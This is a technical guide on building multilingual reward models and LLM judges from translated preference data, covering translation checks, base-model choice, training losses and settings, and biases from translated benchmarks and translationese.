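For a scalar reward model, the developer should translate the prompt and both answers into the same language. *CroCo* (2026) tested what happens when languages don't match, using DPO on pairs in seven languages. Results were best overall when the prompt was in the language of the chosen answer. Switching the prompt to the language of the rejected answer lowered performance in six of the seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. Italian improved, but it had only four test sets. The experiment trained language models directly rather than reward models, but a reward model could also learn to use a language mismatch as a shortcut.

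A judge's training data has more parts to translate than a preference pair. Zubiaga and colleagues started from the Feedback Collection, the 100,000 English items used to train Prometheus. Each item contains a prompt, an answer, a reference answer, a rubric, and written feedback ending in a score. They gave the translation model the text as JSON, a format with named fields, and asked for all the fields in one reply. They set the temperature to 0.2 to keep randomness low.

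They then trained 8B judges on two versions of the data: a full translation into Spanish or Basque, and a partial translation that covered only the prompt and the answer and left the rubric and the judge's instructions in English. On RECON with English rubrics, scores from judges trained on the partial translation had a correlation of 0.73 with the gold scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on the full translation.

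The comparison gives partial translation an advantage, because the other judges were trained on fully translated data, with no English rubrics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even those judges did better with English rubrics than with translated ones.

Other work mostly supports leaving rubrics in English. In *mR3*, which covers 72 languages, English was the most effective language for both the instructions and the judge's reasoning. Pombal and colleagues kept rubrics in English when they compared translated with native data, and reached similar conclusions when they translated the rubrics too. So translating the rubric may do little harm in some set-ups, but it costs more and there is no sign that it helps. However, Zubiaga and colleagues found that neither approach was clearly better on FLASK, their out-of-domain test.

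To check whether translation errors in the test had affected their results, Zubiaga and colleagues also compared the judges' scores on the Spanish and Basque versions of RECON before and after the professional translators' corrections. Only one of 12 combinations of base model and training data showed a statistically significant difference, which was small and could easily have arisen by chance across 12 tests.

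The translators made more changes to the Basque than to the Spanish. BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, was 0.63 between the two Basque versions and 0.87 between the Spanish ones, although Basque's many word endings probably lower its score. Some rough wording in a test therefore seems to have little effect on the judges. The check did not cover the training data, which the translators left uncorrected.

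### Code, refusals and prompts about English

Translation should leave code and formulas unchanged. Zubiaga and colleagues told their translation model to copy code, variables and special characters exactly, and to keep technical terms that have no accepted translation. A script can check this by comparing the code blocks and formulas in the two versions. Some items will still translate badly. Gureja and colleagues removed coding tasks about library documentation, Excel functions and Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, for this reason.

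Safety pairs need care because the rejected answer often contains harmful content, and a language model may soften it or refuse to translate it. Nishimwe and colleagues had to screen for refusals, and they describe censorship in which a joke about having "killed myself" over a boring match becomes "harmed myself". If a script saves the translator's refusal as the translation of a harmful answer, the pair contains two refusals and no longer expresses a preference. A developer should search for refusals that have no counterpart in the English text and send those items to a dedicated translation model.

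The labels may also need review. Some of the native speakers who checked M-RewardBench preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. In one disputed Indonesian item, about using valerian root or kava for anxiety, one answer refused and the other gave instructions. The researchers settled such cases according to what the Safety items were meant to test. A developer has to make the same kind of decision about training data. If a product should be more or less cautious than the English dataset, even a careful translation of the pairs will reproduce the wrong policy.

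It is best to remove prompts about English itself, as Gureja and colleagues did for M-RewardBench. In one such prompt, the user asks for grammar corrections to a restaurant review, and the better answer removes an unnecessary comma. The pair makes no sense if the comma rule doesn't apply in the target language or the translator has already corrected the review. They also removed prompts built on concepts that are hard to express in other languages. These removals and the coding filter took out about 4% of RewardBench, and most training sets can lose that much without serious harm.

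Filtering for translation quality will not catch prompts that translate well but for which people elsewhere would prefer the other answer. Gureja and colleagues found some cases in which native speakers reversed the English preference, but their test does not measure cultural preferences systematically. For topics such as etiquette, food or family, a developer should either have native speakers check the labels or use native data instead.

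### Checking and filtering

The evidence for the following filters comes from translated tests and machine translation research. None of these studies trained one reward model on filtered pairs and another on unfiltered ones, so it makes sense to start with the checks that are easiest to run.

The first thing to check is whether the output is complete. In *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), GPT-4o mini translated 20 tests into Bengali and returned every item as JSON. A script checked that all the fields were there and the correct answers were unchanged, and the researchers retranslated the items that failed. The whole job cost about $200. For preference pairs, the script should also look for text that doesn't belong. Yang's team discarded an entire translation of RewardBench 2 because gpt-oss, the model that produced it, had left its reasoning in the output.

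The second check is whether the text is in the right language. *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds a language identifier, GlotLID, because language models can exploit neural quality scores by translating into the wrong language. Developers should exempt pairs from this check if the English original also switches language, since that may be why the answer was rejected.

Quality scores are still useful for finding poor translations. COMET-Kiwi predicts how a person would rate a translation. Because it needs only the source and the translation, not a human translation for comparison, *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) recommends it for large-scale filtering. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) examined five tests translated into 20 languages. In tests with lower COMET scores, mistranslations made up a higher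 share of the errors that a language model marked. Since both methods are automatic, the researchers recommend using them to decide what people should review first, not to replace human review.

Filtering translated preference pairs by a fixed quality score is risky. *M²PO* (2025) shows that quality scores are uncertain when a translation covers only part of the source, because fluent wording hides what is missing. Also, a faithful translation of a rambling, ungrammatical rejected answer may well get a low score, while a version that the translator has cleaned up gets a high one. A strict cut-off could then remove good pairs and keep damaged ones. Retranslating or reviewing low-scoring items is safer than deleting them automatically.

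A language model can do part of that review. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a cycle for translated tests. A judge scores each item and marks the errors, and items need a score of at least 98 to pass. A model corrects the items that fail, and the judge scores them again. People then review everything that still fails, along with 20% of the corrected items that passed. For preference pairs, the judge's rubric would also need a question about whether each answer still has its original faults. Otherwise, the correction step may repair those faults, which is the kind of change the review should catch.

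The last check is whether the preference still holds after translation. One way to test this is to adapt Yang's test and run a few reward models trained on neither version over a sample of the English pairs and their translations. If accuracy drops sharply on the translations in one category, the developer should read those pairs. The developer should not delete every pair the models get wrong, because that would also remove correct pairs that current models misjudge in the target language.

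Native speakers should also see a sample of pairs in random order, without labels, and choose the better answer, as they did for M-RewardBench. With 200 pairs, a disagreement rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem before training starts.

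## Choosing a base model and training it

A small reward model's ability comes mostly from its base model, so it helps to compare several base models before tuning the training settings. The base model also largely determines which languages the reward model handles well, regardless of the language of the preference pairs.

### Comparing base models

Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the English training set of Prometheus 2. Two were Mistral 7B, the base model of Prometheus 2, and Qwen2.5 7B, which became the base of their own 7B judge. The other two, EuroLLM 9B and Aya Expanse 8B, come from projects that gave more weight to languages other than English. The last column gives the win rates from the best-of-30 test in French, Chinese and Hindi.

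| Base model | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | RewardBench | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 54.3 | 70.8 | 61.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 72.5 | 62.6 | 75.2 | 63.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.3 | 59.0 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2 | 64.6 | 77.7 | 61.4 |

In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, replacing Mistral with Qwen2.5 as the base model raised the M-RewardBench score by almost 14 points, while none of their changes to the training data moved it by as much as 1.5. For picking answers, the base model made a difference of less than 3 points and the training data a difference of 9. A developer who mainly wants to select answers should therefore put more effort into the data.

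The two more multilingual models scored below Qwen2.5 on M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. EuroLLM was the best at picking answers, but by less than 2 points. The study doesn't report how Mistral, EuroLLM and Aya scored before training. Qwen2.5 scored 78.0 on M-RewardBench before training, so the table may mostly show how well each model could already judge.

A developer can usually choose a base model by comparing how well the candidates judge before fine-tuning, but *mR3* reports an exception. It fine-tuned several base models on the same multilingual data, including Qwen2.5 14B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on written-out reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model scored 68.5 on M-RewardBench, compared with 77.2 for Qwen. Afterwards, the DeepSeek model scored 87.1 and Qwen scored 85.4.

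The DeepSeek model's score before training probably understated its ability. It scored 22% on INCLUDE, a four-option test of knowledge in 44 languages. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so many of its outputs were probably not valid answers. A developer comparing models before fine-tuning should count invalid outputs separately from wrong verdicts, since fine-tuning can easily fix the format.

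A newer base model can outperform a larger one. After the same training, Qwen3 4B scored 87.6 on M-RewardBench, two points more than Qwen2.5 14B, and also led on MM-Eval and on IndoPref, a test of Indonesian preferences. The older 14B model was slightly better only on INCLUDE and on detecting toxic text. Other open models have appeared since Qwen3, so testing recent releases matters more than using Qwen3 specifically.

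### When the language is poorly covered

For a Basque judge, Zubiaga and colleagues found that a model specialised in the language was the better starting point. They fine-tuned the 8B Latxa, the Basque version of Llama 3.1, on the original English judging data, and the ordinary 8B Llama 3.1 on a Basque translation of that data. On the Basque version of RECON, the Latxa judge's scores correlated with the gold scores at 0.76, and the Llama judge's at 0.72.

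It is unclear how much of this came from the fine-tuning, because two tables in the study give different Basque correlations for Latxa 8B before fine-tuning, 0.75 and 0.46. If 0.75 is right, Latxa could already judge Basque almost as well as it did after training.

This result is compatible with the lower benchmark scores of EuroLLM and Aya. Latxa started as a strong general model, and its developers added Basque. EuroLLM and Aya cover many languages but scored below Qwen2.5 even on the English benchmark. Most of the languages in M-RewardBench are also ones that a strong general model handles reasonably well, while ordinary Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.39 in Basque without training. So a developer should take the strongest general model unless it clearly performs poorly in the target language, and in that case look for a specialised version of a strong model. The preference data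 can stay in English if the base model already works well in the target language.

### How large the model should be

Training and size can partly replace each other. The table shows how the three Qwen3 models in *mR3* scored before and after training.

| Model | M-RewardBench, before | M-RewardBench, after | MM-Eval, before | MM-Eval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
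| Qwen3 8B | 86.6 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.5 | 89.2 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

Each trained model roughly matches or slightly beats the next larger one without training. A developer who needs only a few thousand judgements could therefore skip training and run the 14B model as it is. Training is worthwhile when the reward model has to score millions of answers, because the smaller model costs less to run per answer.

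The gain on M-RewardBench shrinks from 3.1 points at 4B to 0.7 at 14B. Zubiaga and colleagues saw a similar pattern at a larger scale. After training on English, Spanish and Basque together, Latxa 70B was no better than Latxa 8B on the English and Spanish versions of RECON, and only slightly better on the Basque one (0.83 against 0.81).

A developer can run three or four recent models of an affordable size as judges on a few hundred pairs in the target language. The models should be instruction-tuned (already trained to follow requests), as most of the base models above are. For a scalar reward model, the results are only a rough guide because the developer can't test the scoring layer before training it, so it is worth training the best two candidates rather than one.

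### Training a scalar reward model

Once the base model has a scoring layer in place of the one that predicts the next token, training goes through the preference pairs in four steps:

1. Write out the prompt with the chosen answer, and the prompt with the rejected answer, both in the base model's own chat format.
2. Run both texts through the model and read the number at the last token of each. These numbers are the scores r_chosen and r_rejected.
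3. Calculate the loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the chosen answer, so lowering the loss makes the recorded preferences more probable under the model. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37.

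The adjustment is larger when the model is more wrong. The derivative of the loss with respect to either score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the chosen response being preferred. The adjustment raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount.

| Score gap | Probability | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
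| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin and much more from pairs it gets wrong. These include pairs that are mislabelled because translation reversed the preference. Once the model has learned to rank most pairs correctly, the mislabelled ones have the largest effect, which is one more reason to check translated pairs before training.

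Developers usually train scalar reward models for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The loss never reaches zero, because widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers it a little further. On a second or third pass, the model can keep lowering the loss by memorising the pairs.

Two mistakes are easy to make in step 2. The first is taking the score from the padding that training software adds to shorter texts in a batch, instead of from the last real token. The second is cutting long texts to a maximum length in a way that removes the end of the answer, so the model scores an unfinished text. This happens more often in languages such as Basque, where the same content takes more tokens.

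### Training a judge

Training a scalar reward model requires only preference pairs, but training a judge also requires written judgements for it to imitate. Producing these judgements is most of the work, and *mR3* describes the process in the most detail.

Each training item has an instruction, the user's input, one or two answers and a rubric. The judge has to produce a chain of reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict. The verdict is a score, a choice between two answers, or "true" or "false". The researchers built their training set in six steps:

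1. They pooled more than 3 million examples in 125 languages from six public datasets. These contain human votes on chatbot answers, the pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, translated knowledge questions, maths problems, coding problems and safety examples. For the maths and coding problems, GPT-5 wrote wrong solutions, so that the judge would also see items whose correct verdict is "false".
2. GPT-4.1 wrote English rubrics for the datasets that had none, in several wordings.
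3. The teacher model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, judged the examples in three language set-ups. In one, the instruction, rubric and reasoning were all in English. In another, the instruction and rubric were in the language of the input and the reasoning in English. In the last, everything was in the language of the input.
4. They kept an example only if the teacher reached the correct verdict in all three set-ups.
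5. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, tried each example five times. They dropped those it got right every time, which left 441,199.
6. They kept everything from the four smaller datasets, along with the knowledge and safety examples that the smaller model had got right at most twice. They then filled up the set with easier examples until it had 100,000.

Step 4 let the researchers compare the three language set-ups on identical items, but it removes examples where the teacher's judgment differs from the human label. The trained judge can therefore learn little about human preferences that the teacher's judgments don't reflect. The step probably also removes more examples in languages that the teacher handles badly.

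The resulting set covers 72 languages unevenly. Eight high-resource languages supply 61% of the items, while about 20 others supply only 34 items in total. About half of the set consists of safety examples, and only 36% comes from the two collections of human preferences. A developer who wants a judge for everyday chat in one or two languages would need a different balance.

The researchers also removed knowledge questions that closely matched questions in INCLUDE. They compared texts across languages because a training set can contain translated test questions. Anyone training on translated data should do the same.

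Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the base model to reproduce the teacher's judgements token by token. The loss for each token is the negative natural log of the probability that the model gives it, based on the item and the judgement so far. If the model gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. A judgement may be hundreds of tokens long, and only a few of them state the verdict, so the loss mostly measures how well the model imitates the teacher's wording. A developer should also track how often the verdict is right.

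The same process works on a smaller scale for translated preference pairs. A strong open model writes a judgement of each pair in English, and the developer keeps the judgements that agree with the label. The chosen answer should come first in half of the pairs, or the judge may learn to prefer one position. A company that wants to sell the judge can write its own rubrics to avoid the question of whether OpenAI's terms allow training on text from GPT-4.1.

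### What made a difference in mR3

The researchers tested most of their choices on the 4B model. The last column is the average of seven tests, including the four shown. The paper's ablation tables swap the headings of MM-Eval and IndoPref, so the figures here follow its main results table.

| Training of Qwen3 4B | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
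| None | 84.5 | 80.1 | 68.8 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 items | 86.1 | 79.3 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 80.5 |
| 25,000 items | 86.0 | 79.6 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 80.4 |
| 50,000 items | 86.4 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| 100,000 items | 87.6 | 82.6 | 72.2 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| 100,000 items in random order | 87.1 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 89.6 | 81.7 |
| Weaker teacher | 84.6 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| 50,000 items, then reinforcement learning on 50,000 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 66.1 | 87.7 | 80.4 |

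The quality of the teacher mattered most. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the judgements instead of GPT-OSS-120B, the trained judge was worse on average than the base model, Qwen3 4B. On INCLUDE, its score fell from 61.5 to 54.2. The 20B model is a slightly better judge than Qwen3 4B, by about two points on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, but that advantage was not enough to improve the trained judge on average. A developer should check that the teacher is clearly better than the base model in the target language before paying for 100,000 judgements.

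**Amount of data.** The average score hardly changed between 10,000 and 50,000 training items, then rose by 1.5 points at 100,000. The researchers suggest that smaller sets cover 72 languages too thinly, but that doesn't explain why increasing the data from 10,000 to 50,000 items made almost no difference. With 10,000 or 25,000 items, the judge scored below the base model on MM-Eval. Poor results from a small trial are therefore weak evidence against a larger run.

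Random order is a reasonable default for the training items. When the researchers sorted them from easy to hard, first by how often the smaller model had solved them and then by length, the score rose only 0.4 points over random order. Training on English from easy to hard and then on the other languages in the same way was worse, at 80.3.

**Reasoning language.** The trained 14B judge scored 89.1 on M-RewardBench when both the rubric and its reasoning were in English, 89.2 when only the rubric was in the target language, and 87.7 when both were in the target language. The base model's score fell further when both were switched, from 88.4 to 82.5. Reasoning in the target language therefore lowers a trained judge's score only slightly in languages with a fair amount of data. That drop may be acceptable where local reviewers need to read the explanations, and several of the native speakers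 who rated the judge's reasoning preferred it in their own language.

Translating the teacher's English reasoning into the target language is a poor way to train a judge to reason in that language. In the low-resource languages of INCLUDE, a 4B judge trained on translated reasoning scored 43.0, about the same as the model before fine-tuning when it reasoned in those languages. A judge trained on reasoning the teacher wrote directly in the target language scored 56.3, and one that reasoned in English scored 60.9.

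*mR3* reprints tests from R3, its English predecessor. R3's accuracy on RM-Bench was 83.5, compared with 71.2 when it was trained without reasoning and 76.3 when it was trained without rubrics. Leaving out the short explanation made almost no difference. Training on a random sample of the data gave 77.0, which supports filtering the examples, at least in English.

### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

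In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label, so it doesn't need a teacher's text for every item. This seems well suited to translated preference pairs, which come with labels but no written judgements.

In *mR3*, however, reinforcement learning did worse than more supervised training. The researchers took the 4B judge trained on 50,000 items and continued with reinforcement learning on another 50,000. Compared with stopping at 50,000, this improved results on maths, knowledge questions and toxic text detection by 1 to 3 points, but lowered accuracy on M-RewardBench and RewardBench by more than a point and on IndoPref by almost 5. The gains were mostly on questions with a definite answer, and the losses were on general comparisons of answers. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards the right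 verdict but doesn't teach the judge to reason through the rubric.

It also used much more compute. Three epochs took about two days on 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or roughly 770 GPU hours. Three epochs of supervised training on 100,000 items took about eight hours on four GPUs, or 32 GPU hours, excluding the time the teacher needed to write the judgements.

One comparison on one small model does not settle whether supervised training or reinforcement learning works better. RM-R1, a 14B judge trained with reinforcement learning, scored 85.5 on M-RewardBench, level with Qwen2.5 14B after supervised training on the mR3 data. Even so, a team with a limited budget and a good teacher model is better off trying supervised training first. Reinforcement learning makes more sense later, for subjects such as maths where a script can check the answers.

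### Settings to start from

The three studies used the following settings for their judges.

| Setting | *mR3* | Zubiaga and colleagues | Pombal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 4B, 8B, 14B | 8B, 70B | 3B, 7B, 14B |
| Training items | 100,000 | 100,000 per language | 480,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Batch size | 1, with 16 accumulation steps | 1, with 4 accumulation steps | 32 |
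| Maximum length in tokens | 16,384 | 8,100 | 4,096 |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Accumulation steps save memory by adding up the adjustments from several small batches before applying them. For a judge of 4 to 14 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.00001 and up to three epochs are a sensible start. Both teams that used this rate had searched over several values first. For a scalar reward model, the same range of learning rates with a single epoch seems reasonable to try.

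The maximum length should depend on the data. Zubiaga and colleagues chose 8,100 tokens so that their longest Basque inputs would fit. Judges that write long reasoning need more, because the verdict comes at the end and is lost if the software cuts the judgement off.

*mR3* and Zubiaga and colleagues both updated all of the model's weights. With a standard Adam optimiser set-up, this takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8B model, plus memory for the text being processed. An H100 has 80 GB, so *mR3* spread each Qwen3 model over four H100s and moved some of the data into CPU memory.

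LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its two LoRA matrices at rank 16 have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An 8B model's frozen weights take up 16 GB, so training can fit on a single large GPU.

Some evidence suggests that LoRA is good enough. One version of R3 used it to train Qwen3 14B on only 4,000 English items. Accuracy rose from 89.7 to 91.0 on RewardBench but fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. These results don't show how LoRA compares with full training, because nobody trained the same model on the same data both ways. A team with one GPU can start with LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full training.

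### Signs of a failed run

Problems in training a scalar reward model show up first in the loss. Before training, the new layer gives both answers about the same score, so the loss should start near 0.69, its value when the scores are equal. If it stays there, the model is learning nothing, perhaps because of a padding error or because the script mixes up chosen and rejected answers in part of the data. If accuracy approaches 100% on the training pairs but stops improving on held-out pairs, the model is memorising.

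Training on several languages can also reduce accuracy in English. Averaged over the 8B models of Zubiaga and colleagues, judges trained only on English had a correlation of 0.84 on the English RECON, and those trained on English, Spanish and Basque had 0.79. That loss is acceptable in exchange for better Spanish and Basque, since the models' English correlation was only 0.60 before this training. The result for Llama 70B is more worrying, because training on the three languages lowered its English correlation from 0.81 to 0.79.

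A score below the untouched base model is the clearest warning sign, but it needs a closer look before the run is discarded. The 14B judge of Pombal and colleagues scored below its base model on M-RewardBench (79.5 versus 80.8) and RewardBench (79.7 versus 82.4). But it beat the base model by 9 points on MM-Eval, and was also much better at picking answers and ranking literary translations.

On MM-Eval, the 14B judge's accuracy on Arabic safety items rose from 43% to 93%, but its accuracy on Chinese chat items fell from 88% to 73%. The 7B judge's accuracy on the same Chinese items fell from 85% to 59%. The Chinese chat set appears to contain only about 40 items, but the 7B judge also lost around 10 points or more on chat in Spanish, German, Catalan and Russian. This may be because its training data defined the better answer by a rubric, while people ranked the chat answers by general preference.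 A developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed these losses.

If a judge gives scores, their distribution can reveal a problem that the loss doesn't. Zubiaga and colleagues chose checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, by the loss on held-out items from the training data. Those items resemble the training set too closely to show what happens on other material. On FLASK, their out-of-domain test, Latxa 70B gave the top score of 5 to more answers after each epoch of training.

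It is therefore worth saving a checkpoint after every epoch and testing each one, along with the untouched base model, on held-out pairs in English and the target language, with results broken down by category. The developer should use these pairs to choose a checkpoint and use the final test set only once, at the end. *mR3* reports the best result from any epoch, which probably makes its scores slightly too high. If no checkpoint beats the untouched model at the reward model's intended task, the developer should use the untouched model as the judge.

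## Testing the model when the benchmarks are translated too

A developer who trains a reward model on translated preference pairs usually has to test it on translated pairs too, because most languages have little other test data. Self-translation bias can then inflate the model's score. The test also contains little or no text that people originally wrote in the language, so problems with such text go unnoticed.

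### When training data and test share a translator

Preferred Networks noticed self-translation bias because it had translated RewardBench 2 into Japanese three times, using Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-235B and its own translation model. Yang compares three versions of the company's 31B scalar reward model, each trained with Japanese data from one of these translators. Each version scored highest on the test translated by the same model as its training data. The one trained on Gemma's translations scored 85.5 on Gemma's translation of the test and 72.1 on the company's.

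Self-translation bias may not explain all of this 13.4-point gap. The second test could be harder, or its translation could have lost more of the difference between good and bad answers. Changing the translator of M-RewardBench had a much smaller effect, but Gureja and colleagues did not test models matched to either translator.

To separate the two effects, a developer needs a second model trained on the other translator's output. Suppose it scored 80 on its own translator's test and 76 on Gemma's (invented figures). The average home advantage would be ((85.5 − 72.1) + (80 − 76)) / 2, or 8.7 points. If one test is harder for both models, one difference grows and the other shrinks by the same amount, so the average doesn't change.

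Yang's explanation, that a reward model trained on a translator's style rewards that style again at test time, must be incomplete. The same translator translated all the answers to each prompt, so a fixed bonus for familiar style would raise their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The model may be better at telling good answers from bad ones in wording it has seen before. Or it may have learned how the translator alters the worse answers, for example by shortening them, which wouldn't help with untranslated answers.

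### What averaging over translators leaves in

The company's own translator produced both the final model's Japanese training data and one of the three test translations, which gives the model an advantage on that test. Yang says averaging over the three translations leaves no model with such an advantage, but averaging only divides it by three.

The final model's home advantage would have to be 15 points to explain its whole five-point lead over the strongest open reward model, but one point would be enough to explain its 0.3-point lead over NVIDIA's 72B model.

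A developer can avoid this by leaving the training translator out of the average. But averaging can't remove traces that all the translators share. They all start from the same English sentences and may follow the English wording too closely, so training on any translation could help on every translated test. The prompts also reflect what English speakers ask about, and the labels reflect which answers they prefer.

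A reasonable procedure for the translated part of the testing is:

1. Choose at least two translators that produced none of the training data, preferably from different model families than the base model and any teacher model.
2. Translate the same English items with each of them, keeping the prompt and all its answers in one call.
3. Add a version from the training translator, to measure the home advantage.
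4. Score the new model on every version, along with a model trained only on the English pairs.
5. Report the results separately, then average only the versions from the outside translators.

If the new model beats the English-trained one only on the benchmark version made by the translator that also translated its training data, the gain is probably self-translation bias. Detecting this bias requires versions from more than one translator. For example, *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used only Gemini 3 Pro to translate a test of judges that assess answers about images. Two of the judges tested were also Gemini models, so an advantage for them is hard to rule out.

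Adding another translator is probably a higher priority than having people correct the translations. Zubiaga and colleagues found with RECON that such corrections did not systematically change how the judges compared. Their result doesn't contradict the Japanese finding, because correcting a translation usually leaves much of the original translator's wording in place.

### How much of a difference is chance

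If a model gets 88% of M-RewardBench's 2,869 items in one language right, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 2,869) = 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 1.2 points either way. The margin grows quickly in smaller tests and in single categories:

| Items | Margin of error at 88% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,869 | ±1.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points |
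| 500 | ±2.8 points |
| 200 | ±4.5 points |
| 40 | ±10 points |

The items in M-RewardBench are parallel translations across 23 languages, so a model that gets an item wrong in French will often get it wrong in Spanish too. If r is the average correlation between results on the same item in two languages, the margin for the overall average is 1.2 × √((1 + 22r) / 23). With r = 0.5, it is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.25 if the languages were independent samples. Testing in 23 languages therefore makes the average only slightly more precise than testing in one. The same applies to averaging over several translations into one language.

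A developer can avoid estimating r by resampling the English items. A script draws 2,869 items at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the translations of each drawn item together. It then recalculates the average and repeats the process about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the margin of error.

When two models are scored on the same items, only the items on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that on a test of 2,869 items, model A alone is right on 115 and model B alone on 86. A leads by 29 items, or 1.0 point. The standard error of the lead is about √(115 + 86) / 2,869, or 0.49 points, which gives a margin of error just under 1.0, so the lead is barely larger than chance would explain. If the models disagreed on twice as many items, the same lead would be well within the margin.

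Comparing two models in 23 languages also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about one language would show a significant difference even if the models were equally good. Anyone who finds a surprising result in one language should check it on new items before acting on it.

### Do judges prefer translated wording?

A judge that favors translationese could still score well on a translated benchmark, because both answers in each pair contain it. The bias shows up when one answer sounds natural and the other reads like a translation.

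Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether an LLM judge favours translated text over human text. They took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a set of reading exercises. Ten of the languages were high-resource, ten medium-resource and ten low-resource. They made a second version of each human text by back-translation (translating it into another language and back). The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. The judge chose the better version twice, with the order reversed the second time.

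The bias measure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the machine version, counting only pairs for which it chose the same text both times. If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and chooses the machine version in 24 of those, its bias is 24 / 160 = 0.15.

GPT-4o's bias was higher the fewer resources a language had. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a systematic preference for machine-translated text, but GPT-4o may simply be worse at lower-resource languages. A judge that can't tell the two versions apart would score about 0.5, so weak ability in a language also raises the measure.

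The paper's results by language fit this simpler explanation. In these tests, the machine version also contained a deliberate error. The base model's bias on open-ended questions was 0.045 in English but 0.472 in Yoruba, meaning it chose the faulty Yoruba text almost half the time. That is a serious failure, but no judge in these results preferred the machine version overall in any language. The "human" text can also be a good translation. Belebele has the same exercises in every language, so most of its texts must be translations of some kind.

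There is also some evidence of a real preference, though it is correlational. Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each version was to a language model that had seen an English translation. When judges chose the machine version, it tended to be more predictable than the human one. The judges also seemed to favour text whose internal representation was closer to that of English, although an appendix reports the opposite relationship.

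### The Swedish evidence

A study of Swedish suggests the same. For *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) collected 600 subtitle sentences that an older translation system had rendered unnaturally, and a native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each. In one item, the system translated "poor little thing" with a Swedish word for "thing" that applies only to objects.

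The researchers then checked which version was assigned a higher probability per token by each of 16 open language models. Without the English sentence in the prompt, the idiomatic version scored higher in 46 to 58% of cases. When the prompt contained the English sentence and asked for a translation, this fell to between 32 and 49%. Adding earlier lines of dialogue generally raised the percentage, and the best model reached 57% with five earlier lines.

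Kunz and colleagues compared sentence probabilities, so their results don't show what verdict a judge would give. They do suggest that a preference for literal wording can be present in the base model before reward training. The effect of the English sentence may also be a concern for judges given a reference answer in English. A developer can check this by running the same pairs with and without the reference.

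### Training a judge to ignore translation traces

Zhang and colleagues propose a training method called DIBJudge to reduce the bias. It works in five steps:

1. A small encoder turns the text into two internal representations, one for quality and one for traces of translation.
2. The judge reads only the quality channel and learns to give the correct verdict from it. A penalty limits how much information this channel can carry.
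3. The other channel is trained on two tasks that depend on translation traces: matching texts with their back-translations, and predicting how probable a text is.
4. A further penalty applies when the two channels vary together. This pushes information about translation out of the quality channel.
5. After training, the judge uses the quality channel alone.

The total loss is the judge's ordinary loss plus a weighted term for each of steps 2 to 4. For step 4, the method calculates the covariance between every feature in one channel and every feature in the other, then adds up the squares. The sum is zero when no feature in one channel is linearly correlated with any feature in the other.

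The researchers trained Qwen3 models on the mR3 data, with and without DIBJudge. Bias was 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.168 with only the information limit, and 0.083 with the full method. Accuracy on M-RewardBench also improved. They then trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine text using the judge's internal representations. It was right 82.4% of the time with the ordinary judge and 50.3% with DIBJudge's quality channel, no better than guessing.

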